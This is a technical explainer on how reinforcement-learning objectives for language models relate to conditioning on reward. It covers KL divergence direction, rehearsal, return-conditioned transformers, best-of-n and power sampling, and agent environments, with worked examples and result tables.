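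Computing p(y) requires the normalising constant Z, which for this target is the base model's success rate on each question. The team estimated Z from the four answers the method samples anyway. Estimating it from 128 base model answers instead did not clearly improve the results.

The same framework covers a much older method, in which developers sample answers once from the base model, keep the correct ones and finetune on them. This minimises the forward KL to the filtered model. The filtered finetuning in *RL in Name Only?* instead samples from the model as it changes. An answer that becomes more common then appears more often in the next round of training data, so small initial differences in frequency can grow.

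The team trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT on about 10,000 theorems and tested it on 200 others. The last column of the table shows the entropy of the *premises*, the known results that the model cites in its proofs.

| Method | pass@1 | pass@256 | Entropy of premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| GRPO with β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
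| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% | 3.23 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |

Raising α makes the model more accurate on a single attempt but reduces its coverage and the variety of its proofs. The comparison by difficulty fits this pattern. GRPO made many theorems of medium difficulty easy but made others unsolvable within 256 attempts. With α = 0.25, or with the stronger KL penalty, fewer theorems became easy and only three became unsolvable. On one theorem the team examined closely, GRPO produced 16 identical proofs.

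These results are clearer evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and coverage than of an advantage for any particular divergence. The run with β = 0.1 minimises a reverse KL, but it covered slightly more theorems than the base model. The bonus for unlikely proofs changes only how GRPO assigns credit, and it did about as well as α-DPG with α = 0.9. The test set is also so small that one theorem is worth half a percentage point. Coverage was 86.0% with α = 0.96 and 81.5% with α = 0.97, a difference of nine theorems between almost identical settings. The 1.5-point lead of α = 0.25 over GRPO with the KL penalty is only three theorems.

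Kruszewski and colleagues don't know whether the divergence matters because it changes the best model training can reach or because it changes the route training takes. They propose, but haven't run, a test that starts with a low α to encourage coverage and raises it gradually. If the final model is more varied than one trained with a high α throughout, the route matters. The toy example, where a gentler start prevented much of the collapse, suggests it might.

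### Rehearsing what the base model knew

*The Choice of Divergence* changes the penalty for moving away from the base model and leaves the reward as it is. Before training, the base model answers each question eight times. If nearly all eight answers are right, the question goes into a rehearsal set. On the other questions, the model trains on reward with no penalty, so that it can move as far from the base model as it needs to.

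With a forward KL penalty, rehearsal amounts to supervised finetuning on stored correct answers from the base model. The paper also tests the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The next table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training to write database queries. The model trained on questions from Bird, so Spider tests whether its abilities carry over to other databases. The last column averages pass@k on mathematics, which the training didn't include.

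| Method | Bird, one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL penalty | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL with rehearsal | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon with rehearsal | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

On Bird, the reverse KL penalty preserved coverage just as well as the forward one did. The two differed much more on other tasks, where the reverse KL gave no protection and did worse than GRPO in mathematics. This suggests that rehearsal mainly helps by preventing forgetting, which is a broader problem than losing alternative solutions to the same question.

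This may be because developers estimate the two penalties from different samples. They estimate a reverse KL penalty from the current model's outputs, so an answer the model has stopped producing no longer affects the estimate. Rehearsal uses stored answers from the base model, which keep appearing in training even if the current model would no longer write them. Rehearsal therefore changes the direction of the divergence and also gives the model information that its own samples lack.

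Rehearsing a small share of the questions helped a lot. When the team rehearsed only the 692 of 8,958 questions that the base model had answered correctly eight times out of eight, pass@16 on Bird was still 73.5%. Coverage and accuracy again moved in opposite directions when the team rehearsed every question. Pass@16 rose to 76.6%, above the base model, but accuracy with a single answer fell to 57.4%, below GRPO.

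In mathematics, the gains held for both models. Qwen's average pass@k was 70.4% with the forward KL and 70.7% with Jensen–Shannon, compared with 67.7% for GRPO. For Llama, the two methods limited the decline in pass@k but didn't raise it above the base model's level. They reached 54.4% and 54.2%, slightly below the base model's 55.1%.

### Matching a distribution within each group

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, also blame the reverse KL, but their method, DMPO, doesn't need samples from the target or the base model. It builds a target distribution over the group of answers that GRPO has sampled for a question. Each answer's share is proportional to exp(r/τ), where r is its reward and the temperature τ controls how strongly the target favours high rewards. DMPO then compares these shares with the relative probabilities the model gives the answers, adjusted for length,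 and adds the average squared difference to GRPO's loss.

With two correct and two wrong answers, rewards of 1 and 0, and τ = 1, the target gives each correct answer a share of 37% and each wrong one 13%. Unlike the filtered model, it gives wrong answers more than a quarter of the total, and it gives the two correct answers equal shares even if the base model strongly preferred one of them.

The experiments used puzzles such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, where many solutions are valid but few are nearly optimal. The reward rose with the quality of the solution, because a reward for validity alone would not train the model to improve on the first valid solution it found. The main score compares each solution with one from a good conventional algorithm and counts invalid solutions as zero. DMPO scored 43.9% on puzzles in text and GRPO scored 40.1%. On puzzles with images,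 DMPO scored 43.1% and GRPO 38.4%. On six mathematics benchmarks, DMPO's average accuracy was 44.5% and GRPO's was 42.5%.

These gains are useful, but they don't isolate the effect of the KL's direction. DMPO replaces the forward KL, which the team considered too unstable, with a squared difference. On the puzzles with images, training on the matching term alone scored 38.5%, almost the same as GRPO alone, so the improvement came from combining them. DMPO also ended up with lower entropy than GRPO, which the team interprets as more confident reasoning. The main results measure answer quality and don't include pass@k, so they can't show whether DMPO would prevent the crossing that Yue and colleagues found.

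The target covers only the sampled answers, so it can't restore a solution that the model has stopped producing. It can only reduce the rate at which one sampled solution replaces another.

### Is the direction of the KL to blame?

Other researchers disagree that the reverse KL is the problem. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that the reverse KL works better for mathematics, and *All Work And No Play* (2026) argues that forward KL penalties fail as well. These claims are easier to compare with the results above if we separate two uses of a divergence. It can penalize moving away from the base model, and so help determine the target. It can also measure the distance to a target already chosen, where it affects how training approaches that target and which approximation it ends with.

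Kruszewski and colleagues fix the target and change the distance, while Li, Zhou and colleagues change the penalty. A result about one choice doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

For right-or-wrong rewards, changing the direction of the penalty makes surprisingly little difference to the target. Suppose we maximise

E[r(y)] − β KL(π₀, π_θ)

which uses the forward KL as the penalty. At the optimum, a slight shift of probability between any two outputs must bring no gain, and this gives

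π(y) = β π₀(y) / (c − r(y))

where c is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. All correct answers have the same reward, so they all have the same denominator and keep the base model's ratios. The reverse KL penalty does this too. From a base rate of 10%, a forward penalty with β = 0.1125 gives exactly the same target as a reverse penalty with β = 0.228, and both are correct 90% of the time.

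Any difference in variety among the correct answers must then come from the limits of the network, noise in the samples or the path of training. This fits the experiments fairly well. The forward penalty helped most when it was combined with stored answers from the base model, and a strong reverse penalty was enough to preserve coverage in Lean.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that the loss of variety comes from the target distribution that the training objective defines. They argue that variety depends less on the direction of the KL than on the strength of the penalty and the size of the rewards, relative to the base model's probabilities. With common settings, such as a weak penalty and equal rewards for all correct answers, the target tends to have a single peak, so even a model that matched it perfectly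 would lack variety.

Suppose a theorem has two kinds of proof, and the base model produces one 9.9% of the time and the other 0.1% of the time. The filtered model produces them 99% and 1% of the time. With a forward or reverse penalty of any strength, the ratio stays at 99 to 1. An α-divergence that measures the distance to the filtered model can't correct this imbalance either.

To make both proofs equally common, we have to change the reward. Under a reverse KL penalty, a bonus of β log 99 for the rarer proof offsets its lower starting probability. At β = 0.01 the bonus is 0.046, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct proof. GX-Chen and colleagues use small adjustments of this kind and report better quality and more variety with both language models and models that generate molecules.

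Their proposal removes the base model's strong preference for some correct answers by equalising the rewards' effects, whereas the filtered model keeps that preference along with the base model's other habits among correct answers. For an assistant that writes ordinary prose, the preference may contain useful information about which correct answers sound natural, but for a theorem prover with 256 attempts, it mostly means that about 253 of them go to the same kind of proof.

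## Can reward be a condition instead of a goal?

The training methods covered so far mostly raise or lower the probability of an output according to its reward. A developer can instead treat the reward as part of the data. Supervised training teaches the network which behaviour goes with which outcome, and the developer later asks for behaviour that goes with a good outcome. This training objective doesn't favour high rewards over low ones.

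Suppose we sample many city suggestions from the base model, write the rater's reward in front of each one and train a copy of the model on the result. If we prompt it with a reward of 1, a perfectly trained copy suggests Rome 60% of the time and Oslo 40%, which are the base model's proportions among the answers that earned 1. If we prompt it with a reward of 2, it always suggests Quito.

Applying Bayes' rule one token at a time gives the same result, as *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows for actions in general. We multiply the probability of each action in the data by the chance of getting the requested return after that action, then divide by the chance of getting that return before it. "Visit" has a probability of 0.7 in the data, and the chance of a reward of 1 is 0.5 before "Visit" and 3/7 after it, so the new probability of "Visit" is 0.7 ×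 (3/7)/0.5 = 0.6. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, and the data come from the base model, requesting a right answer gives the filtered model.

### Decision Transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied this idea to video games and simulated robots. They worked on *offline* reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories and can't try anything new. They replaced each recorded reward with the *return-to-go*, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end, because the network has to choose actions according to future reward. Each step of a trajectory then becomes three tokens:

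R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

Here R is the return-to-go, s the state and a the action. A GPT-like transformer learns to predict each action from the tokens before it. At test time, the user supplies a desired return and the starting state. The network picks an action, the environment responds with a reward and a new state, and the program subtracts the reward from the requested return. If the user requests 10 points and the first action earns 3, the next request is for 7.

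The team compared the Decision Transformer with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a leading offline method that learns values with Bellman equations. On four Atari games, it scored higher than CQL on Breakout and Seaquest, slightly lower on Pong and far lower on Qbert. On nine simulated walking and running tasks, it averaged 74.7 and CQL averaged 63.9, on a scale where 100 is expert performance.

The Decision Transformer's clearest advantage was on the Key-to-Door task. The player passes through three rooms and gets a reward at the door in the last one, but only after picking up a key in the first. After training on 10,000 random trajectories, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time and CQL 13.3%. A Bellman method like CQL has to pass the value of the key back through many steps, whereas the Decision Transformer's training data includes the final return beside the decision to pick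 up the key.

Imitating only the successful trajectories worked just as well, though, with a success rate of 95.1%. On a set of eight robot tasks, imitating the best 10% of the data averaged 56.7 and the Decision Transformer averaged 56.1. This kind of imitation is filtered finetuning in another setting. With plenty of data, conditioning on the return added little to throwing the bad trajectories away. Conditioning helped more on Atari, where the team used only 1% of the recorded play, probably because even poor play teaches a network how the game works. On Breakout, the Decision Transformer scored 267.5, compared with 28.5 for imitating the best tenth of the data and 138.9 for imitating all of it.

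*Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) introduced the Trajectory Transformer at the same time. This method uses the sequence model for planning, so the model learns to predict states and rewards as well as actions. To choose an action, it generates several possible continuations of the trajectory and keeps those with the highest sum of predicted reward so far and predicted return-to-go. It extends these, carries out the first action of the best plan and plans again. Reward is a goal in this method, but the plans stay realistic because the model samples them from what it has learned about recorded behaviour.

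The better version averaged 78.9 on the nine walking and running tasks. Janner and colleagues list CQL at 77.6, which would put it ahead of the Decision Transformer, so their ranking depends on whose CQL results we use. Planning was slow, sometimes taking several seconds per action. For single-turn text, where the next state is already known, such a planner would only need to predict the reward.

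### Reward tokens for text

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) used the same idea to make GPT-2 less toxic. The method samples continuations of many prompts, scores them and sorts them by reward into five equal groups. It then puts a reward token specific to each group in front of the text. The model trains on all five groups with the usual language modelling loss and a KL penalty averaged over the original model's next-token probabilities. It then generates new outputs from the top group's token, and the method scores them, adds them to the pool and sorts everything again. Because the groups are relative, the reward needed to reach the top group rises as the pool improves.

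The team sampled 25 continuations for each of 10,000 test prompts. The chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 52% with the original GPT-2 to 4.4% with PPO and 3.5% with *Quark*. *Quark*'s text was also slightly more fluent than PPO's, as measured by a larger GPT-2 model, and about as varied. The toxicity scores came from the same classifier that supplied the training reward, which could make both methods look better than they are. Human raters saw no difference in toxicity between *Quark* and PPO on these prompts, but they favoured *Quark* on prompts from a different dataset.

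Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, moved the reward tokens into pretraining. They scored every sentence or line of code in the corpus and put a "good" or "bad" token in front of it, depending on whether its score passed a threshold. They pretrained models on the marked text in the ordinary way, then generated new text starting from the "good" token. The models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.3 billion tokens. Their text had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after standard pretraining.

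This *conditional training* gave the best overall balance between following preferences and keeping general abilities. Its reward tokens let a network learn from bad text without imitating it by default. Removing low-scoring documents from the corpus also reduced bad content, and worked better than conditional training for code style, but it reduced general ability the most on two of the three tasks. Another alternative, reward-weighted regression, multiplies each passage's loss by exp(r/β), the same factor as in the tilted distribution. It reduced bad content only slightly.

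Introducing reward tokens early also helped. The model that had them throughout pretraining scored 0.0013 on avoiding personal information (lower is better), compared with 0.0018 for one that got them only in the second half. The team left out finetuning by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty because it couldn't get competitive results, so the experiments don't show that reward tokens beat a well-tuned RLHF pipeline. The experiments are also small by current standards. Google's PaLM 2, which the paper cites as follow-up work, used control tokens on a fraction of its pretraining data and got good results for toxicity.

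### Requests outside the data and missing feedback

Conditioning is undefined for an outcome that never happens. If we request a reward of 3 for a city suggestion and no suggestion ever earns a 3, Bayes' rule gives 0/0, and the network's answer depends on how it extrapolates. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that performance follows the requested return up to about the highest return in the data and then drops sharply. Chen and colleagues got more than the recorded maximum on some games, such as Seaquest, but a user can't rely on this. *Quark* avoids the problem by requesting the top group, which always contains examples. A separate problem is that a high return may have come from luck.

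A network trained only on recorded data also gets no feedback on what it produces in response to a request. If it has learned incorrectly what counts as "good" text, nothing in training corrects the error. Korbak, Shi and colleagues used another language model to search for prompts that led to bad outputs. Their models were much more robust to these prompts than standard models were, but the outputs were still getting worse after ten rounds of searching.

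*Quark* does get this feedback because it scores its own new outputs, and Lu and colleagues describe it as an online reinforcement learning algorithm. Its loss is still the log-probability of example text plus a penalty, so the form of the loss doesn't determine what kind of method it is, as with filtered finetuning.

### Combining parts of different trajectories

Suppose the cyclist has a record of three rides. On the first, she rode from the office to the bridge in 10 minutes, then took a slow road home for another 30. On the second, she rode home from the office by a different route in 35 minutes. On the third, she rode from the library to the bridge, then took a fast road home in another 10 minutes. The best route home from the office goes over the bridge and along the fast road and takes 20 minutes, but she has never ridden the whole route in one trip.

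The return-conditioned network's training data contains no 20-minute ride from the office. The closest example is the 35-minute ride, so the network may well avoid the bridge. A Bellman method learns from the library ride that the bridge is 10 minutes from home, and can use this to work out that the bridge is the best choice from the office. Researchers call this *stitching*, and it works here because two rides passed through the same state.

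Janner and colleagues report results for a maze task in which a method must join recorded trajectories to get a simulated robot to a goal. On the four medium and large versions, the Decision Transformer scored 0, and implicit Q-learning, a Bellman method, scored between 39.6 and 71.2. The Trajectory Transformer scored between 60 and 100 when it used implicit Q-learning's values to guide its planning.

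More data of the same kind may not solve this. In *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) explain stitching as generalisation to pairs of states and goals that never occur together in the data. They argue that supervised methods shouldn't be expected to generalise this way even with very large datasets and models, though adding artificially recombined examples can help. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls stitching "the central limitation" of the approach.

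A possible remedy is to request, at every state, the best return available from there. Chen and colleagues did this in a small example, in which a network trained on random walks through a graph found the shortest paths. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) similarly adds an estimate of the chance of reaching the goal and maximises that estimate. But knowing the best return available from a state means knowing its value, so these remedies bring back part of what conditioning was meant to replace.

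For text, the recorded answers to one prompt form a tree, and every complete path through that tree is itself a recorded answer. If we treat each prefix as a separate state, a Bellman method can't combine parts of these answers into a better one. To join the opening of one proof to the ending of another, it needs a network that recognises different prefixes as similar, or a state description that merges them, such as the current board in a puzzle.

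### Rejection sampling and best-of-n

A developer who has a way to check answers can also condition a model on success without changing its weights. The simplest method is rejection sampling, which means sampling answers until one passes the check.

Suppose the base model is correct 10% of the time. Getting a correct answer then takes ten samples on average, although the first ten will all fail in 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of cases. A particular correct answer y is the accepted one if it comes first, or second after one failure, or third after two, and so on. The total probability is

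π₀(y) × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = π₀(y)/0.1

which is exactly the probability of y under the base model conditioned on correctness. No training run described so far reaches the filtered model exactly, but rejection sampling does it with a few lines of code. The drawback is that every new question needs a checker and about ten answers, or about a hundred if the base model is correct only 1% of the time. A model trained on the same rewards needs neither.

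*Best-of-n* sampling draws a fixed number of answers, n, and keeps the one with the highest score. With n = 10 and the same base model, the result is correct 65% of the time. The method also works with graded rewards, but it uses only their ranking. For the city request with n = 4, it suggests Quito 34% of the time, Paris 3%, and Rome or Oslo otherwise. These percentages would be the same if the reward for Quito were 1.01 instead of 2.

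Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was under the base model, so its KL divergence from the base model is at most log n. In the city example, the divergence is 0.50 nats for an expected reward of 1.32. The tilted distribution with the same expected reward has a divergence of 0.44 nats, so best-of-n is almost as close to the base model as possible for that reward. As n grows, best-of-n keeps only the top-scoring answer, so it loses variety and is sensitive to scoring errors in the same way as reward maximisation.

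### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Rejection sampling wastes computation by finishing answers that are already going badly. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that drops weak answers before they are complete. Its target distribution is proportional to the base model's probability multiplied by any non-negative score of the whole text, such as exp(r/β) or a checker's verdict.

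The method keeps many partial texts at once. It extends each by one token and gives it a weight, then draws a new set with replacement in proportion to the weights, which copies promising texts and drops poor ones. The weights come from a *twist function*, which estimates how well a partial text will turn out. The ideal twist is the average final score over the base model's completions of the partial text. For our target, this is exp(V/β), where V is the partial text's soft value.

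Suppose we start a thousand answers to the city request, with β = 1. About 700 begin with "Visit" and 300 with "Try". The ideal twists are 1.74 and 4.28, so after resampling about 487 begin with "Visit" and 513 with "Try". This matches the tilted distribution's probability of 0.513 for "Try".

In practice, the developer has to train a network to estimate the twists. If the estimates are poor, the method needs more partial texts to get close to the target, but the target doesn't change, because the last step uses the true score. A PPO critic makes similar estimates, so a method designed purely for sampling from a distribution also learns values for prefixes.

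The same technique can test other methods. It gives a lower bound on log Z and, if an exact sample from the target is available, an upper bound too. Together, they limit the KL divergence between the samples and the target in both directions. Zhao and colleagues suggest using these bounds to detect when PPO has dropped some of the target's outputs.

### Sharpening the base model

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) samples from the *power distribution*, which raises the base model's probability for each complete answer to a power α and normalises the results. This is a tilted distribution whose reward is the base model's own log-probability, with 1/β = α − 1, so the method uses no external reward. The paper uses α = 4, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

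Lowering the sampling temperature also sharpens a model, but one token at a time. Suppose a model has three possible answers. One starts with "A" and has a probability of 0.4, and the other two start with "B" and have a probability of 0.3 each. At α = 4, the power distribution starts with "A" 61% of the time, because the most likely complete answer starts with "A". Sampling at the corresponding temperature of 1/4 starts with "A" 16% of the time, because the first word is chosen using only the first words' probabilities, which are 0.4 for "A" and 0.6 for "B".

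Nobody can normalise over all possible answers, so Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm:

1. Extend the text by a block of 192 tokens.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and regenerate everything after it.
3. Keep the new version or return to the old one, according to their relative probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then go on to the next block.

If the base model itself proposed the rewrites, the method would always keep a rewrite that was more likely than the old version, and would keep one that was half as likely one time in eight. Karan and Du instead propose rewrites at a low temperature and adjust the rule for keeping them to account for this. With enough repetitions, the samples follow the power distribution.

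The table shows accuracy with a single final answer on 500 MATH problems and on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. The GRPO models were trained only on mathematics.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | Phi-3.5-mini, MATH | Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 40.0% | 21.3% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 47.8% | 58.5% |
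| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 50.8% | 73.2% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 40.6% | 13.4% |

On Qwen, power sampling nearly matched GRPO in mathematics and beat it in programming. Its very large lead on Phi is due more to a poor GRPO run, which barely improved the model in mathematics and made it worse at programming, than to power sampling itself. With several samples per question, power sampling also solved more MATH problems than GRPO and at least as many as the base model.

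For answers of 679 tokens, the average length on MATH, power sampling generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. This multiple grows in proportion to length, so with the same settings, an answer ten times as long would take about 88 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Karan and Du estimate that answering a set of questions this way takes about as much compute as one pass of GRPO training over a set of the same size. But power sampling needs the extra compute for every new question, while a trained model can answer new questions with much less.

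Later methods reduce this computation. *Power-SMC* (2026) replaces the repeated rewriting with sequential Monte Carlo and reports comparable accuracy 7 to 40 times faster. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the rewriting where the next token is uncertain, because the power distribution differs from the base model mainly there. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) also tried generating 32 answers and keeping the one with the highest probability under the base model, and found this consistently weaker than power sampling.

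### How much of the gain from training is sharpening?

In Karan and Du's results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, GRPO adds 28.9 points to the base model's score and power sampling adds 25.2, or 87% as much. But lowering the temperature alone adds 19.4 points. Power sampling's gain over that low-temperature score is 61% of GRPO's.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found a much smaller share. They used newer base models, a different training set and a baseline temperature of 0.6. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B-Base. *Greedy decoding* means always taking the most likely next token.

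| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 71.1% | 10.0% | 9.6% |
| Greedy decoding | 71.8% | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| Power sampling | 73.5% | 9.6% | 13.8% |
| GRPO | 84.4% | 23.1% | 22.9% |

On MATH-500, power sampling achieved 18% of GRPO's gain for this model and 19% and 27% for two others. On the harder AIME problems, it did no better overall than greedy decoding. Part of the shortfall may come from the sampler. AIME answers are long, and power sampling nearly doubled the share that ended in repetition or never reached a final answer. Ten rewrites per block may be too few to get close to the power distribution, so the test is stronger evidence against the method as people use it than against sharpening in principle.

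In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the base model write the answers but substituted the GRPO model's most likely next token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%. The GRPO model scored 19.3%, so the substitutions recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the GRPO model does, raised accuracy to 13.2%. When they also used the base model's own top token wherever the two models later disagreed, accuracy was 14.7%. So much of the gain came from choosing tokens that the base model did not rank first, which sharpening each token choice can't do.

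This counts against the idea that training only makes the base model's most likely choices more frequent, but not against the idea that training conditions the base model on success. In the city request, raising the base model's probabilities to the fourth power makes it suggest Paris 72% of the time and lowers its expected reward from 0.70 to 0.28. Conditioning on a reward of 2 instead makes it suggest Quito, its least likely answer. Conditioning on correctness can likewise make an unlikely token more probable if the base model reaches a correct answer more often after that token. This increase can come entirely from solutions the base model could already produce.

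## What changes when the model acts in an environment?

An agent writes only part of its transcript, whereas a model that answers a question in a single turn writes every token after the prompt. When the agent runs a command, calls a search engine or asks the user something, the next tokens come from the environment. As a result, the transcript has features that single-turn text lacks, including transitions that the model can't predict, and conditioning on success no longer leads to the same behaviour as maximising a penalised reward.

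### One episode of a coding agent

Suppose a user reports that some customers can't log in to a website and asks an agent to repair it.

| Turn | What the model writes | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A command to list the files | The names of 40 files |
| 2 | A command to run the tests | Two failures, both in the code that reads dates |
| 3 | A change to that code | A message that the file is saved |
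| 4 | A command to run the tests again | No failures |
| 5 | A report to the user | – |

The reward is 1 if the website then passes a further set of tests that the agent never sees, and 0 otherwise.

Researchers usually describe such an episode as a partially observable Markov decision process. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives a typical definition. The hidden state here includes the contents of every file, the installed software and what the user really wants. The agent receives an observation oₜ, such as the output of a command, and chooses its action aₜ from the history

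hₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The history is the transcript so far, and *From Novice to Expert* (2024), a paper on training agents step by step, calls it the state. The prefix can therefore still serve as the state, but the model no longer chooses all the tokens that extend it. Within a turn, the transitions are as predictable as in any other text. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), for example, the model writes its reasoning and then an action, and the transitions become uncertain only when the action takes effect.

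Some of this uncertainty is real randomness, as when a test fails because a server is slow, but much of it comes from the model's lack of information. *Reflect-RL* (Zhou, Du and Li, 2024) trained small language models to explore a repository of files with commands such as "ls" and "cat". Its environments are deterministic, but the model still can't know what a file contains before opening it. Randomness and missing information look the same to the agent because both make its next observation uncertain.

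Different sequences of actions can also lead to the same state, as in chess. For example, if an agent edits two separate files, the repository ends up the same whichever it edits first. Some actions are irreversible. A model can correct a wrong step in its reasoning on the next line, but it can't take back an email it has sent or restore a deleted database that has no backup.

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes actions that only produce text from actions that query a tool or change the environment. This distinction is less clear in conversation. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) treats the conversation as the state and the user's replies as the dynamics, so a sentence to the user, like a command, has uncertain effects.

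### Why observation tokens stay out of the training loss

The probability of a whole transcript is a product of two kinds of factor:

p_θ(transcript) = Πₜ π_θ(aₜ | hₜ) × P(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

The factors π_θ belong to the model, and the factors P belong to the environment. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the terms for the environment don't depend on θ, so they drop out of the policy gradient:

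∇E[R] = E[R Σₜ ∇log π_θ(aₜ | hₜ)]

Developers therefore mask the observation tokens. The model still conditions on them, but they don't count towards the loss. The environment's factors also cancel in the KL penalty, because the trained model and the base model act in the same environment.

The network computes a probability for every observation token, so a programmer could include these tokens in the loss by mistake. Suppose a command returns "0 failures" half the time, and the reward is 1 in exactly those episodes. Weighting the whole transcript by its reward would teach the model to predict "0 failures" after the command every time. The model would get worse at predicting the environment, and if no real tool supplied the output, it would write "0 failures" itself.

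Zhou and colleagues compute the loss only on the model's own output, in both supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning. Before their agent acts, it also reads a short reflection on the situation, written by a separate model with frozen weights. When they used one model for both jobs and computed gradients only on the action, the reflections became much worse. Leaving observations out of the loss is harmless because they don't depend on the model's parameters, but the model's own reasoning does, so training can damage it even if it is left out of the loss.

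### Conditioning on success treats luck as a choice

Suppose an agent can choose between two actions. Action A, a small repair, always earns a reward of 1. Action B, a rewrite, earns +3 or −3 with equal probability, so its average reward is 0. The base model chooses each action half the time, and β = 1.

If we condition on exp(r) as before, A's weight is e¹ = 2.72, and B's is the average of e³ and e⁻³, which is 10.07. The conditioned model therefore chooses B with probability 10.07/12.79 = 0.787. If we instead maximise the average reward minus the KL penalty, and the coin stays fair, the weights are e¹ for A and e⁰ for B, and the best policy chooses A with probability 0.731.

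| Model | Probability of A | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| Conditioned on exp(r) | 0.213 | 0.21 |
| Best policy for the penalised objective | 0.731 | 0.73 |

Conditioning made the agent worse. In the conditioned distribution, B wins 99.75% of the time because conditioning changed the coin's odds as well as the choice of action, but the real coin is still fair.

Rejection sampling makes the mistake easier to see. Suppose we run the base model many times in a simulation and accept each run with a probability proportional to exp(r). About 79% of the accepted runs contain B, and nearly all of those are wins. This is fine if we can keep the accepted run itself. A patch that passed its tests in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, still works afterwards, and the failed attempts used only computing time. But if we copy only the actions and carry them out in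 the real world, the coin is flipped again, and B loses half the time.

A weaker penalty makes the problem worse. At β = 0.25, the conditioned model chooses B more than 99.9% of the time, while the best policy for the penalised objective chooses A 98% of the time.

### How control as inference keeps chance fixed

Levine (2018), *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, describes *control as inference*. This method adds a yes-or-no variable to each step of an episode, which is "yes" with probability exp(r), and infers which actions are likely given that every variable is "yes". In a deterministic environment, this gives the best policy for a reward with an entropy bonus. That objective is the same as the penalised one when the base model is uniform. In a random environment, the inferred policy is too optimistic, and the paper explains both why this happens and how to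 correct it.

The difference lies in how the method values an action with an uncertain result. Exact inference gives

Q(h, a) = r + β log E[exp(V/β)]

where the average is over the next observations and V is the soft value afterwards. A very good outcome dominates this average even if it is unlikely. The corrected version is

Q(h, a) = r + E[V]

For action B, the first formula gives 2.31 and the second gives 0, while both give 1 for action A. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) says exact inference assumes that the next states will "conspire" to make good outcomes more likely. In Levine's account, the agent behaves as if it had some control over the environment, with a penalty for departing from the true probabilities.

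Levine corrects this with structured variational inference. The method still looks for the distribution over episodes with the smallest reverse KL from the posterior, but it fixes the environment's probabilities at their true values, so only the policy can vary. It then takes a soft maximum over the agent's choices and an ordinary average over chance outcomes.

The earlier identity for the penalised objective still holds if we apply it to whole transcripts:

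J = β [log Z − KL(p_θ, p*)]

A flexible enough model could bring the divergence down to zero in single-turn text, but not here, because the coin is biased under p* and the model can't change the coin's odds. In the example, log Z is 1.86 and the best possible J is 0.62, so the divergence is at least 1.24 nats however good the network is.

In a random environment, the two directions of the KL can disagree even when the network can represent any policy, whereas for single-turn text they disagree only when the network can't represent the target. Minimising the reverse KL gives a policy that chooses A with probability 0.731. Minimising the forward KL, KL(p*, p_θ), copies the action probabilities of p*, so the policy chooses B with probability 0.787. A developer who collects transcripts from the base model once, weights them by exp(r) and finetunes on them is minimising the forward KL and will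 get the policy that usually gambles on B.

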